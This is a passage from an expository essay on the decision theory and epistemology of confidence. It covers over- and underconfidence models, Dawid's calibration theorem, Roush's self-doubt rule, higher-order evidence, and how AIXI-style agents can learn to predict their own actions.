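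### Is overconfidence worse than underconfidence?

The spiral is worse when wrong actions do more harm. In a simpler version of the model, the result is ability plus the fundamental, minus a penalty for any mismatch between the action and the fundamental. Suppose an agent overrates its ability by 1. If each unit of mismatch lowers the result by 0.5, the agent will end up underrating its environment by 2 and losing 1 per attempt. If each unit lowers the result by 0.9, it will underrate its environment by 10 and lose 9 per attempt.

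An underconfident agent does much less damage than an overconfident one. Its results are better than it expected, so it becomes too optimistic about its environment. But acting on that optimism lowers its results, which brings its belief about the environment back towards the truth. If it underrates its ability by 1 and each unit of mismatch lowers its results by 0.9, it will overrate its environment by only 0.53 and its results will fall by 0.47.

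Hestermann and Le Yaouanq reach the opposite ranking for an agent that can doubt its ability and leave its environment. In their model, an overconfident agent keeps moving because it expects to do better elsewhere. It collects results from many environments, becomes more realistic about itself, and eventually settles in a good one. An underconfident agent attributes successes to its environment when they are due to its own ability, so it may stay in a poor environment forever. With the success rates from the earlier two-by-two example, an able agent could stay where it succeeds 30% of the time when it could succeed 90% of the time elsewhere. Even an agent that starts out confident can get stuck this way after enough bad luck.

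The two results are compatible because they assume different agents. Heidhues and colleagues' agent stays in one environment and is certain of its ability, while Hestermann and Le Yaouanq's agent can change environments and revise its view of its ability. Overconfidence is therefore likely to be the greater danger for an agent that can do neither, and underconfidence for one that can do both.

Many people may not be as certain of their ability as the first model requires. Galindo ran a laboratory experiment in which people's results depended on their ability, an unknown state and their own choices. She found that biased updating best explained most participants' behaviour. They credited their ability for good news and blamed the state for bad news. Rigid beliefs, or switches between them, best explained the behaviour of a smaller group, and very few participants behaved like ideal Bayesians.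 But biased updating can lead to the same two wrong beliefs as being certain from the start. Heidhues and colleagues show this for an agent that starts out unsure of its ability but consistently overrates its own contribution.

### How effort changes what a result reveals

In Lemoine (2024), in *Rationally misplaced confidence*, agents misjudge themselves on average without being certain of anything false, giving up, or updating wrongly. Each agent chooses an effort *e* and gets the result

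$$\pi = e z + \sqrt{f(e)}\,\varepsilon$$

where *z* is its ability, ε is luck with a variance of 1, and *f*(*e*) is how much luck matters at that level of effort. Effort pays more for an abler agent, so an agent tries harder when it thinks more highly of itself. To learn about its ability, it divides the result by its effort. This gives the true ability plus an error with variance *f*(*e*)/*e*². If luck matters equally at every level of effort, trying harder makes the result more informative.

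Suppose two agents both have a true ability of 20 and start with an estimate of 20 and a variance of 16. Each chooses an effort of 1, and *f* is 16 throughout. One has good luck and raises its estimate to 22, while the other has bad luck and lowers its to 18. The first now chooses an effort of 1.1 and the second an effort of 0.9.

On average, the next attempt moves both agents' estimates back towards 20. The overconfident agent gives its result a weight of 38% because it tried harder, so its estimate falls to 21.25. The underconfident one gives its result a weight of only 29%, so its estimate rises only to 18.58. Their average estimate is now 19.91, which is slightly too low even though both used Bayes' rule correctly, because the overconfident agent corrected its error faster.

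The direction of the bias depends on how quickly the variance due to luck grows with effort. If doubling the effort less than quadruples this variance, harder attempts are more informative and agents become underconfident on average. If it more than quadruples the variance, harder attempts are less informative and agents become overconfident. There is no bias when the elasticity of *f*, the percentage change in *f* for a 1% change in effort, is exactly 2.

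This assumes that each agent's initial estimate is centred on its own ability. If the agents instead all start with the same estimate, which is right on average, and their abilities vary more than they allow for, the bias at first runs in the opposite direction, because the main errors to correct come from the initial estimates rather than from luck. If their uncertainty matches how much abilities vary, the bias after two attempts disappears. This fits a general rule that a Bayesian can't expect its own estimate to drift up or down. Only someone who knows the agents' true abilities can see the bias.

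The bias can also be very small. Lemoine simulated a million agents with the numbers above and found that the average bias peaked in the fourth period and was still at 78% of its peak in the tenth. But his formulas imply that the peak is only about 0.12 on an ability of 20, or 0.6%. The bias would be larger if effort responded more strongly to confidence. Lemoine suggests that it might help explain why long-haul truckers overestimate how far they will drive, but the study he cites didn't measure their effort.

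A manager could use this effect without lying. If she gives detailed feedback after low effort and vague feedback after high effort, her employees will correct underconfidence faster than overconfidence. Even an employee who knows about the policy can do no better than Bayesian updating on the feedback he gets.

### Self-fulfilling confidence

In these models, an agent's beliefs affect what it does, but it still has a true ability that it can estimate correctly or incorrectly. Sometimes the success rate itself depends on the estimate. Suppose an agent that puts its chances at 50% or more tries wholeheartedly and succeeds 70% of the time, while one that puts them lower tries half-heartedly and succeeds 30% of the time. Estimates of 70% and 30% would then both be correct.

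If this agent never gives up and updates from a Beta(1,1) prior, it will end up at 0.7 with probability 70% and at 0.3 with probability 30%, depending on its early luck. It will be well calibrated either way, so comparing its forecasts with its results won't show that it could have done better.

An estimate *c* is accurate if it equals the success rate *g*(*c*) that it produces. Even when confidence affects performance, there may be only one accurate estimate. If *g*(*c*) = 0.2 + 0.6*c*, for example, only 0.5 is accurate. For two estimates to be accurate, the success rate must rise between them by as much as confidence does, which is a large effect. Lemoine's earlier paper cites psychological research which found that confidence improves performance indirectly, by increasing effort and persistence. Several accurate estimates are therefore most plausible for tasks that depend heavily on effort.

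When two estimates would each be accurate if the agent held them, it may be rational to choose the more useful one. An agent that estimates its chance of success at 0.3 would more than double its success rate by raising the estimate to 0.7, and the new estimate would be accurate as soon as the agent adopted it. But the agent can't tell from a record of only half-hearted attempts whether confidence would help. If confidence makes no difference, the agent will give up 0.5 for attempts that are worth only 0.3.

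An agent that controls its effort can avoid this problem. It can try wholeheartedly several times without first believing it will succeed, then revise its estimate of its ability based on the results.

Not every agent has that much control. Lemoine describes a model by Bénabou and Tirole in which a person tends to put off effort, so she has a reason to make her later self more confident. Professor Procrastinate might benefit from doing the same. In another model, Compte and Postlewaite assume that confidence directly improves performance. An inflated estimate can then raise an agent's success rate while still overstating it. With *g*(*c*) = 0.2 + 0.6*c*, an agent that believes 0.9 will succeed 74% of the time, compared with 50% at the accurate estimate. But it will also accept attempts that need an 80% chance of success to break even, and lose 0.06 on each on average.

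Lemoine considers what a parent or manager would want an agent to believe if the agent ignores how effort builds skill and provides information. They would often want the agent to be overoptimistic, so that it tries harder, but also unsure of its estimate, so that it corrects the error quickly. In Lemoine's model, abler agents gain more from effort, so higher confidence leads to more effort. In Galindo's example, however, the best level of effort doesn't depend on the student's ability, and her inflated view of herself eventually halves her effort.

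## Doubting one's own judgement

The student who overrates her ability studies too little because she holds a false belief about herself. Like attempts, beliefs have a track record, because each belief turns out true or false. Suppose an agent has been 90% sure of a hundred claims, 70 of which were true, and is now 90% sure of another. Should it lower its confidence to 70%, even though it has learned nothing new about the claim itself?

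It seems obvious that an agent with a poor track record should doubt its own judgement. But a very plausible principle about belief and a theorem about forecasters who learn from experience both seem to rule this out.

### The self-respect principle

The principle concerns how an agent regards its own present opinion. If *P* stands for the agent's credences and *q* for any claim, then

$$P(q\mid P(q)=x)=x$$

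An agent's confidence in a claim, conditional on that confidence being *x*, should be *x*. Philosophers call this self-respect, because an agent that violated it would disapprove of its own opinion, thinking something like "given that I'm 90% sure, I should be 70% sure". The natural response is to become 70% sure, after which the agent would satisfy the principle again. A person can expect her *later* judgement to be bad, as Ulysses did, but it is harder to see how she could think this of a judgement she is making now.

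The principle follows from the laws of probability with the added assumption that the agent knows its own credences perfectly. An agent's credences don't change when it supposes something it is already certain of, so if it is certain that its confidence in *q* is 90%, supposing this leaves its confidence at 90%.

Even modest self-doubt then seems incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an agent that is more than 99% sure of *q*, but gives more than 5% credence to its being this sure of *q* when *q* is false. If the agent knows how sure it is, it must give more than 5% credence to *q* being false, so it can't be more than 99% sure of *q*. An agent therefore seems unable to admit to being unreliable without contradicting itself, but if it doesn't admit this, it has no reason to revise its belief.

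Roush gives a counterexample in *Second Guessing*. An eyewitness to a murder is 95% confident that John did it. She then learns that psychologists have found eyewitnesses to be much less reliable than most people imagine, and that confident ones tend to be overconfident. She has learned nothing about John, but it would be strange for her to remain 95% confident.

Roush argues that the principle seems undeniable because people confuse two versions of it. The restricted version applies only when the agent has no other beliefs about probabilities that bear on the claim. It means only that being 95% sure is not, by itself, a reason to become more or less sure. The unrestricted version requires the agent to stay at 95% whatever else it believes about its own reliability. The eyewitness violates only the unrestricted version, which has little to support it.

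### A forecaster that expects to be calibrated

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Dawid proved a theorem that seems to make it irrational to learn from one's own miscalibration. The theorem concerns a forecaster who, each evening, states the chance of rain for the next day, knowing all the weather so far. The forecaster starts with a single prior over every possible sequence of daily weather and updates it by conditionalization.

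A critic can test the forecaster on any set of days, such as those with a forecast near 90%. The only restriction is that the critic must decide whether to include a day before seeing its weather. Let *p* be the share of the first *k* days' test days that were rainy, and π the average forecast for those test days. Dawid proved that if the test set goes on forever, the forecaster must give probability 1 to

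$$p_k-\pi_k\to 0$$

The proof tracks the forecaster's error on each test day, which is 1 minus the forecast if it rains and 0 minus the forecast if it doesn't. The forecaster expects this error to average zero, whatever happened on earlier days. Dawid divides the first error by 1, the second by 2, the third by 3, and so on. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the variance of the sum never exceeds about 0.41, so the sum settles to a limit. A standard result about series then implies that the plain average of the errors shrinks to zero.

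A bad record doesn't reduce this certainty. Suppose the forecaster gave a 90% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, and it rained on 70 of them. By its own probabilities, these were independent events, so the chance of 70 or fewer rainy days was about one in 40 million. But independent events carry no information about each other, so the forecaster can't use the record to lower its next forecast from 90% to 70%. If it did, it would have two probabilities for the same event on the same information, and anyone could sell it a bet at 90 cents and buy the same bet back at 70.

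A forecaster's prior already determines how it will respond to every possible record, including bad ones. If the forecaster learns from its errors, its current estimate of 90% already reflects that learning, and lowering it again would count the record twice.

The theorem relies on four assumptions:

1. The forecaster has coherent credences over every possible history and never departs from them.
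2. It learns how each forecast turned out before making the next.
3. It forgets nothing.
4. The critic chooses the test days without knowing their outcomes.

Dawid's result doesn't assume that the days are independent or that the prior is good. In a comment published with Dawid's article, the statistician Joseph Kadane pointed out that someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered one is coherent. He also thought that no one could actually state a complete prior, since it would have to cover their response to every future observation and scientific discovery.

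The second assumption matters a great deal. If someone answers a hundred quiz questions before seeing any of the correct answers, she can coherently treat her answers as exchangeable rather than independent. If only 70 of the answers she was 90% confident in turn out to be true, she can lower her confidence in an answer she hasn't checked yet.

### Certain of something false

A coherent agent that forecasts with the Beta(1,1) count can be certain that it is calibrated when it isn't. Suppose its success rate is 70% after a success and 30% after a failure. It succeeds half the time overall, so its forecasts approach 50% and look well calibrated. But on attempts that follow a success, it forecasts about 50% and succeeds 70% of the time. The agent gave this pattern a probability of zero when it judged its attempts exchangeable, so no amount of evidence will convince it that the pattern exists.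 As *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) explains, a Bayesian can learn about the series it is predicting from its own miscalibration, but will never change its method of inference because of it.

Dawid was troubled that a coherent forecaster must give zero probability to its own long-run miscalibration. He thought a rational agent should never give zero probability to a possibility it can't sensibly ignore, and miscalibration is too common for a realistic forecaster to ignore. He concluded that a forecaster should treat its own probabilities as tentatively as the output of a computer model, and modify or replace them if they conflict badly with the facts. He accepted that this is incoherent and isn't guaranteed to produce better forecasts. Kadane objected that Dawid hadn't said how bad a finite record must be to justify a change, since no finite record rules out good calibration in the long run.

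Dawid wondered whether some prior could avoid the conflict by being calibrated on every possible series. Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none can. Whatever the prior, the chance of rain could depend on the forecast and always differ from it. For instance, if the chance is 10% whenever the forecast is 90%, it will rain after only 10% of the 90% forecasts.

Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, strengthened this result with a game. Two players take turns writing out a record of snowy and snowless days, each adding as many days as she likes. To spoil the forecaster's calibration, the second player writes "snow" whenever the forecast is below 50% and "no snow" otherwise, until the average error is at least a quarter on either the days with low forecasts or those with high ones. She can do this on every turn, so the first player can never permanently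 restore calibration. Every forecaster is therefore miscalibrated on typical series, in the topological sense of "typical", yet every Bayesian forecaster is certain that it will be calibrated.

This undermines the idea that coherence entitles an agent to be certain of its own calibration. It is no reason to expect real forecasters to fail, because the topological sense of "typical" isn't a probability and the weather doesn't respond to forecasts. A forecaster can partly avoid the problem by adding random noise to its forecasts. According to *Experts Don't Cheat*, Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that this lets it be calibrated on every series, but the noise makes its predictions less accurate.

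### Roush's calibration rule

Roush proposes a rule for adjusting a belief in light of one's reliability. Let PR stand for objective probability, so that PR(*q* | *P*(*q*) = *x*) is how likely *q* is to be true when the agent is confident in it to degree *x*. The rule is

$$P\big(q\mid P(q)=x\ \text{and}\ PR(q\mid P(q)=x)=y\big)=y$$

If an agent learns that its confidence in a claim is *x*, and that similar claims are true with probability *y* when it has that confidence, it should change its confidence to *y*. For example, an agent that is 90% confident in a claim, but has been right about similar claims only 70% of the time at that confidence, should lower its confidence to 70%.

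The argument for the rule goes as follows:

1. The agent's confidence in *q* is 90%, and *q* has a 70% chance of being true when its confidence is 90%.
2. So *q* has a 70% chance of being true.
3. An agent that regards a claim's objective chance as 70%, and has no better information, should be 70% confident in it.
4. So the agent should be 70% confident in *q*.

The third step is the Principal Principle, associated with David Lewis. It is why someone who knows a coin is fair should be 50% confident it will land heads. Unrestricted self-respect would keep the agent at 90% confidence, so the two principles conflict whenever confidence and reliability differ. Roush thinks the Principal Principle is much easier to defend.

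The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt* point out that the second step follows from the first only if there is also a high objective probability that the agent has the confidence it has. They avoid the problem by replacing the Principal Principle with a close relative: if *B* is true, and *q* has a 70% chance given *B*, then confidence in *q* should be 70%. Letting *B* be "the agent is 90% confident in *q*" gives Roush's rule directly.

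The rule can also raise confidence. If the agent's 60% claims are true 75% of the time, it should move from 60% to 75%. The agent's evidence about the claim still matters, because it determines whether the agent starts at 60% or 90%, and therefore which part of its record is relevant. If the agent is unsure how reliable it is, it can average the possible rates, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. For example, if it thinks its 90% claims are equally likely to be true 70% or 80% of the time, it should settle on 75%.

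Roush says that the slightest uncertainty about one's confidence or reliability is enough to make this kind of self-doubt coherent, but more seems to be needed. Suppose that the agent accepts the rule and is 99% sure that its confidence is 90% and its reliability at that level is 70%. Its overall confidence in *q* can then be at most 0.99 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 1, or 70.3%, so it can't still be 90% confident. To be coherent, it must either give up the rule or have already lowered its confidence in *q*.

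The simplest fix is to treat the 90% as the agent's initial reading and the 70% as its considered opinion. Roush compares beliefs to thermometer readings, which people trust only as far as they trust the thermometer. This distinction also removes most of the conflict with Dawid, whose forecaster announces only considered opinions. The agent should lower its 90% if that figure is a first impression, but not if it already takes the agent's whole record into account.

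### Applying the rule to other people

Under Roush's rule, an agent should treat its own beliefs like anyone else's. Suppose Alice is 90% confident in a claim, but only half the claims she is 90% confident in are true. Someone who knows this, and nothing else about the matter, should be 50% confident in the claim. Once Alice knows her own record, she should lower her confidence to 50% too.

The rule gives no answer when two equally reliable people disagree. Suppose two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45, and each is right 80% of the time. The rule would make each answer 80% likely, which is impossible because at most one can be correct. Roush concludes that the friends need more information.

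If two friends are each right 80% of the time, you still need to know how often each is right when they disagree. If their errors are independent and they never make the same mistake, they will disagree 36% of the time. Only the first friend will be right in 16% of all cases, only the second in another 16%, and neither in 4%. When they disagree, each answer therefore deserves a confidence of 16/36, or about 44%.

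### When second-guessing stops

An agent that has lowered its confidence from 90% to 70% might look up its record for claims it was 70% sure of. If only 55% of those were true, it seems the agent should lower its confidence to 55%, then check its record at 55%, and so on. Roush connects this repeated checking with chronic self-doubters, whom psychologists have found to be prone to indecision, procrastination and anxiety, though no less intelligent than other people.

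She answers that the agent has looked up the wrong record. It now needs the record of claims that it first held with 90% confidence and then revised to 70%, because these came from a different process than claims it judged 70% likely from the start. If it applies the rule to its original hundred claims, all of them move to 70%, and 70 of the hundred are true, so no further correction is needed.

If the agent keeps using the rule, it will collect new cases that it revised from 90% to 70%. Suppose it has ten, and only five turned out to be true. If the true rate were 70%, five or fewer would be true about 15% of the time, so the agent has little reason to make a second revision. A third revision would need cases that had already been revised twice, and the agent may have none. Each revision requires a more specific record with fewer entries. Roush therefore suspects that the evidence often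 runs out after the first revision, and an agent that keeps doubting itself after that does so without evidence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, stops at about the same point for a different reason. He argues that an agent needs no special skill to judge its judgements of itself, because whatever it has learned about reasoning applies to that reasoning too. He thinks that in practice nothing new happens after the third level, and that an agent has its priorities wrong if it spends more time assessing its own competence than working on the question it is trying to answer.

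### Doubting a proof

Roush's rule can't be used coherently for mathematics, where the laws of probability require certainty about theorems whatever the evidence. *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?* (Christensen, 2007) describes a case where an agent should still become less sure of a theorem.

A logician proves a theorem after having coffee with his friend Jocko, and checks the proof several times. A trusted colleague then tells him that Jocko has been putting a drug in people's coffee. The drug causes reasoning errors in 99% of those who take it, and the other 1% are immune. Those it affects don't notice anything wrong with their thinking, though most notice sweaty palms. The logician's palms are sweaty, but he had attributed this to excitement.

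The logician might argue that his proof shows the theorem is true, and therefore that he hasn't come to believe something false. Christensen replies that this argument would let him ignore any evidence that he had been drugged, however strong. Even if the logician happens to be immune and his proof is therefore correct, he has no way to know this, and he would be irrational to dismiss the warning.

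A flawless track record wouldn't justify certainty, because an agent can reason perfectly up to some moment and then make a mistake. An agent also can't establish its reliability by marking its own work. Suppose it proves 10,000 theorems, is sure of each, and concludes that it has been right 10,000 times in a row. Christensen compares this to checking a car's fuel gauge by assuming the tank holds whatever amount the gauge shows, then noting that the two agree. An agent's track record is useful only if something other than the judgement being tested, such as an independent check of the proofs, determines which of its beliefs were true.

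Christensen concludes that three ideals conflict: an agent's beliefs should respect logic, follow its evidence, and fit its opinion of its own reliability. A logician who is certain of a theorem he has proved ignores the chance that he made a mistake, but if he is less than certain, he violates the laws of probability. Christensen thinks the logician should accept the violation, but has no formula for how far to lower confidence in the theorem. Logical inductors avoid the conflict because they can be uncertain of theorems they haven't yet proved.

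Some philosophers think that evidence of this kind shouldn't lower an agent's confidence at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes another pilot, Aisha, who may be short of oxygen. On this view, her evidence about the fuel strongly supports her conclusion, whatever her oxygen level.

But if the pilot stays confident while admitting that she may have misread her evidence, it is hard to see how she can explain being right except by luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument along these lines by Sophie Horowitz. If a lack of oxygen made the pilot stick to a true belief, she would even have to think it lucky that she was short of oxygen.

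Still, rational confidence can't depend only on an agent's opinion of its own reliability. Christensen imagines two people who have the same modest doubts about themselves and reach the same conclusion, one by excellent reasoning and the other by a series of blunders. If only those doubts mattered, both would be equally rational, which seems wrong.

### Going back to an earlier opinion

The philosopher Darren Bradley has proposed that if an agent believes its judgement has become impaired, it should return to its earlier priors, as it should after losing its memory. Someone who has forgotten what she learned this morning has to fall back on what she believed before. Similarly, an agent that may have been drugged at noon can set aside the conclusions it has reached since then.

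An advantage of this proposal is that the agent doesn't need to know how reliable it is when impaired. Few people have a record of how often they are right at each level of confidence while drugged or short of oxygen. But if the agent isn't impaired, it may discard sound reasoning.

Bradley (2025), in *Higher-Order Evidence and Normative Contextualism*, argued that words like "ought" refer to different things in different contexts, so the true answer to how an agent ought to respond to evidence of its own mistakes varies with context. This could explain why philosophers find both answers about Aisha plausible. On this view, "Aisha ought to stay confident" is true if the question is what her fuel readings support, but false if the question is what someone in her condition can rely on. But she still has to decide whether to fly to Hawaii, and the second question seems more relevant to that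 decision.

### An agent that may be drugged

Suppose an agent answers yes-or-no questions, and "yes" is correct half the time. Answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time when it is sober, but only half the time when it is drugged. Someone flips a coin to decide whether to drug it, and both states feel the same to it. The agent considers a new question and becomes 90% confident in "yes".

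The agent gets the wrong answer if it simply looks up how often its 90% answers were right. It was sober for all of them, so the record shows perfect calibration and gives it no reason to change its confidence. Unrestricted self-respect would also keep its confidence at 90%.

Roush's rule requires a reliability estimate that includes everything the agent knows about its condition. The agent is equally likely to be sober or drugged, so it should be

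$$0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.5=0.7$$

or 70% confident. This assumes that it reaches 90% confidence equally often in both states. If a drugged agent does so twice as often, then being 90% confident is itself a sign of being drugged. The probability that it is drugged rises to 2/3, and its confidence should fall to about 63%.

With the 70% figure, the agent will be underconfident when sober and overconfident when drugged, but well calibrated across both cases. Christensen's argument about the immune logician supports accepting this. A sober agent that stays at 90% will do better on that occasion, but it can't follow the policy "stay at 90% if you are sober" because it can't tell when it is sober.

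The agent can't rely on Dawid's theorem for reassurance. A coherent forecaster that knew about the coin flip would have allowed for the drug and said 70% from the start. If the drug disrupts the calculation itself, the agent's answers no longer come from its prior, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

Returning to earlier priors seems to take the agent back to 50%, its opinion before it thought about the question. That is right if the agent is certainly drugged, but here the agent would be ignoring the even chance that it is sober. Under average squared error, a standard way of scoring forecasts, falling back to 50% and staying at 90% both score 0.25, which is worse than the 0.21 for an agent at 70%.

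The proposal does better if the agent's earlier priors include an opinion about how reliable its later answers would be. Before the coin flip, when it was certainly sober, the agent could have worked out that a 90% answer given afterwards would be right 70% of the time. If it returns to that opinion and then accounts for its new answer, it gets the same 70% as Roush's rule. It also relies on a calculation that the drug can't have affected.

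Yudkowsky favours reasoning mostly about the question itself, recording the outcomes, and correcting errors that the agent can predict. He is wary of agents that judge their reliability only by a broad group they belong to. If a third of the moments when people think they are awake occur in dreams, a person who relied only on that figure would have to conclude that she has a one-in-three chance of being asleep now. He thinks she should use everything else she can observe, even if a dreamer couldn't do the same.

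In the drug case, a test might help the agent judge whether it is sober, since both states feel the same. Suppose the agent answers ten practice questions in the same way as it reached its original answer, and someone else checks them, because a drugged agent might mark its own mistakes as correct. If it is 90% confident in each answer and gets nine right, the probability that it is sober rises from 50% to about 98%, and it can return to 89% confidence in its original answer. If it gets five right, it is almost certainly drugged and should lower that confidence to about 50%. A ten-question test can therefore be more useful to the agent than a long record from days when it was sober.

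## Agents that predict their own actions

A drugged agent can't be sure that its conclusions are sound. An agent can also reach a sound conclusion, choose the right action and then do something else, because a motor sticks or it loses its nerve. It can learn this about itself only if it predicts its own actions, which the idealized agent AIXI doesn't do.

### How AIXI plans

AIXI and its environment take turns. At each step *t*, AIXI sends an action *a* and receives a percept *e*, which consists of an observation and a reward *r*. If *m* is the last step, it chooses its action by the formula

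$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}(r_t+\dots+r_m)\;\xi(e_1\dots e_m\,\|\,a_1\dots a_m)$$

Here ξ is a weighted average over all computable environments, with more initial weight on simpler ones. It gives the probability of a series of percepts if the agent takes a given series of actions. The actions stand to the right of the double bar because they are inputs, to which AIXI assigns no probability.

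The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. AIXI first works out the best last action for every situation it might be in. It uses those answers to find the best second-to-last action, and so on back to the present. The sums average over what the environment might do. The maxima represent AIXI's own later decisions, and AIXI assumes it will choose and carry out the best action each time.

AIXI learns from its percepts by updating its weights on environments with Bayes' rule. The update does not depend on how probable AIXI's own actions were.

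Marušić and Schwenkler argued that a would-be marathon runner shouldn't try to predict whether she will follow through. The AIXI agent never predicts its own actions.

### The radioactive room

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes an example, credited to Samuel Alexander, of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Some rooms are so radioactive that they flip bits in the robot's memory and make it misbehave. If the robot plans as AIXI does, it will keep returning to these rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

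Suppose clearing the debris in a room is worth 1, wandering about the room is worth 0, and working in the corridor is worth 0.6. Inside the room, radiation turns the command "clear" into "wander" 80% of the time. The robot's log records what its body did. After 100 visits, the log shows that the robot cleared debris 20 times, earning 1 each time, and wandered 80 times, earning nothing.

The robot's model of the room is perfect. Clearing always earned 1 and wandering always earned 0, as it predicted. Because it plans to clear the debris on its next visit, it expects to earn 1 and goes in again. It earns 0.2 per visit on average, when it could have earned 0.6 in the corridor. An agent that only counted its successful visits, starting from a Beta(1,1) prior, would estimate its chance of success at 21/102, or about 21%, and stay out.

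AIXI's blind spot is narrower than some critics have claimed. The AI researcher Nate Soares imagined a box of ten prizes from which an agent may take one. The agent could crack the box open and take all ten, but the computation required would heat it up, and the box destroys its contents if it senses too much heat. Soares argued that AIXI couldn't cope because it doesn't know that it runs on hardware. Wyeth disagrees, arguing that if a practical approximation of AIXI controls which computations it runs, it can learn that some of them are followed by heat, as it learns any other regularity. But it can't learn that heat will make it do something other than what it decides.

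One repair is to correct the log. Wyeth and Marcus Hutter, who invented AIXI, devised a version that Wyeth calls hardened AIXI. At every step, it recalculates which action it would have chosen in each past situation and replaces the recorded actions with those. The robot's history then contains a hundred visits on which it chose "clear", 80 of which achieved nothing. Through ordinary learning about its environment, the robot can then learn that the command "clear" rarely works in that room, much as software can learn that its vehicle's brakes are worn.

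### Actions as part of the record

A more direct repair is to predict actions and percepts together. Each hypothesis then describes a whole history, including what the agent does, and the agent averages over all of them:

$$\xi(a_1e_1\dots a_te_t)=\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(a_1e_1\dots a_te_t)$$

Each ν is a hypothesis, and *w* is its initial weight, which is again higher for simpler hypotheses. The agent predicts what an action would lead to by supposing that it takes the action and finding the probabilities of the next percept.

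An agent that predicts its own actions can treat them as evidence about the world, which AIXI can't do. Suppose the robot can't sense radiation and thinks a room is equally likely to be radioactive or safe. It notices that it has driven in a circle for no reason. If it would do this half the time in a radioactive room but only once in a hundred times in a safe one, the probability that the room is radioactive rises to 98%.

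Wyeth recalls that when he first had this idea, he thought he had brilliantly solved the problem, but it caused new ones. One of these is easy to see with a short list of hypotheses. Suppose one hypothesis predicts every percept perfectly but assigns only 50% probability to each of the agent's actions. Another assigns 90% to each actual percept and 60% to each actual action. The second assigns each round a probability of 0.54, compared with 0.50 for the first, so the odds in its favor grow by 8% per round, or by a factor of about 2,200 over a hundred rounds. The agent comes to rely on a worse model of its environment because that model better predicts the agent's own actions.

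A longer list could include a hypothesis that combines the better half of each and beats both. But Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show that even a list of all computable hypotheses doesn't guarantee such a combination. They consider a very simple environment in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and its reward equals its choice. For some sequences of choices, an agent with the joint mixture never reliably learns this rule, and the probability it gives to the whole sequence of correct rewards falls to zero as the sequence gets longer. AIXI's own mixture always gives the correct rewards at least some fixed positive probability, because the copying rule is on its list of environments.

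No computer program could generate the action sequences that cause this failure, so they don't matter for an ordinary agent. They might matter for an agent that plans perfectly against such a mixture, because that agent isn't computable either. Its behaviour is more complex than any hypothesis it has about itself, so realizability fails for its own actions even if its list of hypotheses contains the true environment. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI. They know of no useful guarantee about its actions, so they treat them as if an opponent had picked them. They don't know whether the agent would ever choose one of the harmful sequences.

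The hypotheses include programs that may stop producing output, so the mixture's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter also show that if the agent rescales them to add up to 1, it eventually predicts the percepts of any deterministic computable environment, even if an opponent picks the agent's actions. Whether this extends to environments that involve chance is an open question, though they think it unlikely.

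### Self-AIXI

An agent can avoid mixing up the two kinds of prediction by keeping separate beliefs about its environment and about itself. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), call such an agent Self-AIXI. It has a list of environments, as AIXI does, and also a list of policies. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history *h*. The agent predicts its own next action by averaging over the policies it might be running:

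$$\zeta(a\mid h)=\sum_\pi \omega(\pi\mid h)\,\pi(a\mid h)$$

A policy's weight ω rises when the policy predicts the agent's actions well. Percepts change the weights on environments, and actions change the weights on policies.

Self-AIXI then chooses the action

$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

where *Q* is the total reward it expects, with later rewards discounted, if it takes action *a* now and afterwards behaves as ζ predicts. There is only one maximum in this formula. Self-AIXI picks the best action for the present step and forecasts the rest of its behaviour.

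The robot would eventually stay out of the radioactive room if it planned this way. Suppose it starts out 90% confident that it will clear the debris once inside, and gives that confidence the same weight as ten remembered attempts, nine of them successful. If radiation then overrides its commands on six visits in a row, its estimate falls to 9/16, or 56%. It now expects to earn less by entering than the 0.6 it can earn in the corridor.

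Catt and colleagues instead wanted to avoid planning every future decision, which takes an enormous amount of computation and which an agent like AIXI has to start again after every percept. Self-AIXI uses its past behaviour to predict what it would decide later. At each step it chooses an action that it estimates is at least as good as following the predicted policy, so its behaviour tends to improve slightly on the prediction. It then learns to predict the improved behaviour and improves on that. In their experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two others.

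Meulemans and colleagues extend this to agents that plan a few steps ahead and rely on predictions of their own actions beyond that. If an agent plans five steps ahead and has learned to predict the actions its five-step planning produces, its next plan in effect covers ten steps. Once it has learned to predict the actions those plans produce, its plans cover fifteen, and so on. Under further assumptions, the agent eventually acts as though it planned without limit.

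Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's if two conditions hold. The first is that Self-AIXI's actual policy is on its own list of policies. They didn't give an example of such a list, and it is hard to construct one. If the agent's policy isn't on the list, adding it changes the agent's forecasts of itself. That may change what the agent chooses, and then its policy is no longer the one that was added.

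### Reflective oracles

Two agents that try to predict each other face the same problem, because each has to predict a predictor of itself. Researchers designed reflective oracles to stop this regress. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program could. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than *q*?", where the program may itself consult the oracle.

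A program could try to create a paradox by asking the oracle whether the program is more than 50% likely to output 1, then doing the opposite of what the answer implies. Oakes used the same trick against forecasters, with a chance of rain that always differs from the forecast. A reflective oracle avoids the paradox because it may answer at random when the true probability is exactly the threshold *q*. If it says "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time. The probability of outputting 1 is then exactly 50%, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

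Mathematicians have proved that reflective oracles exist. Wyeth and Hutter report that an ordinary program can approximate one with guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, although nobody can tell when they have settled.

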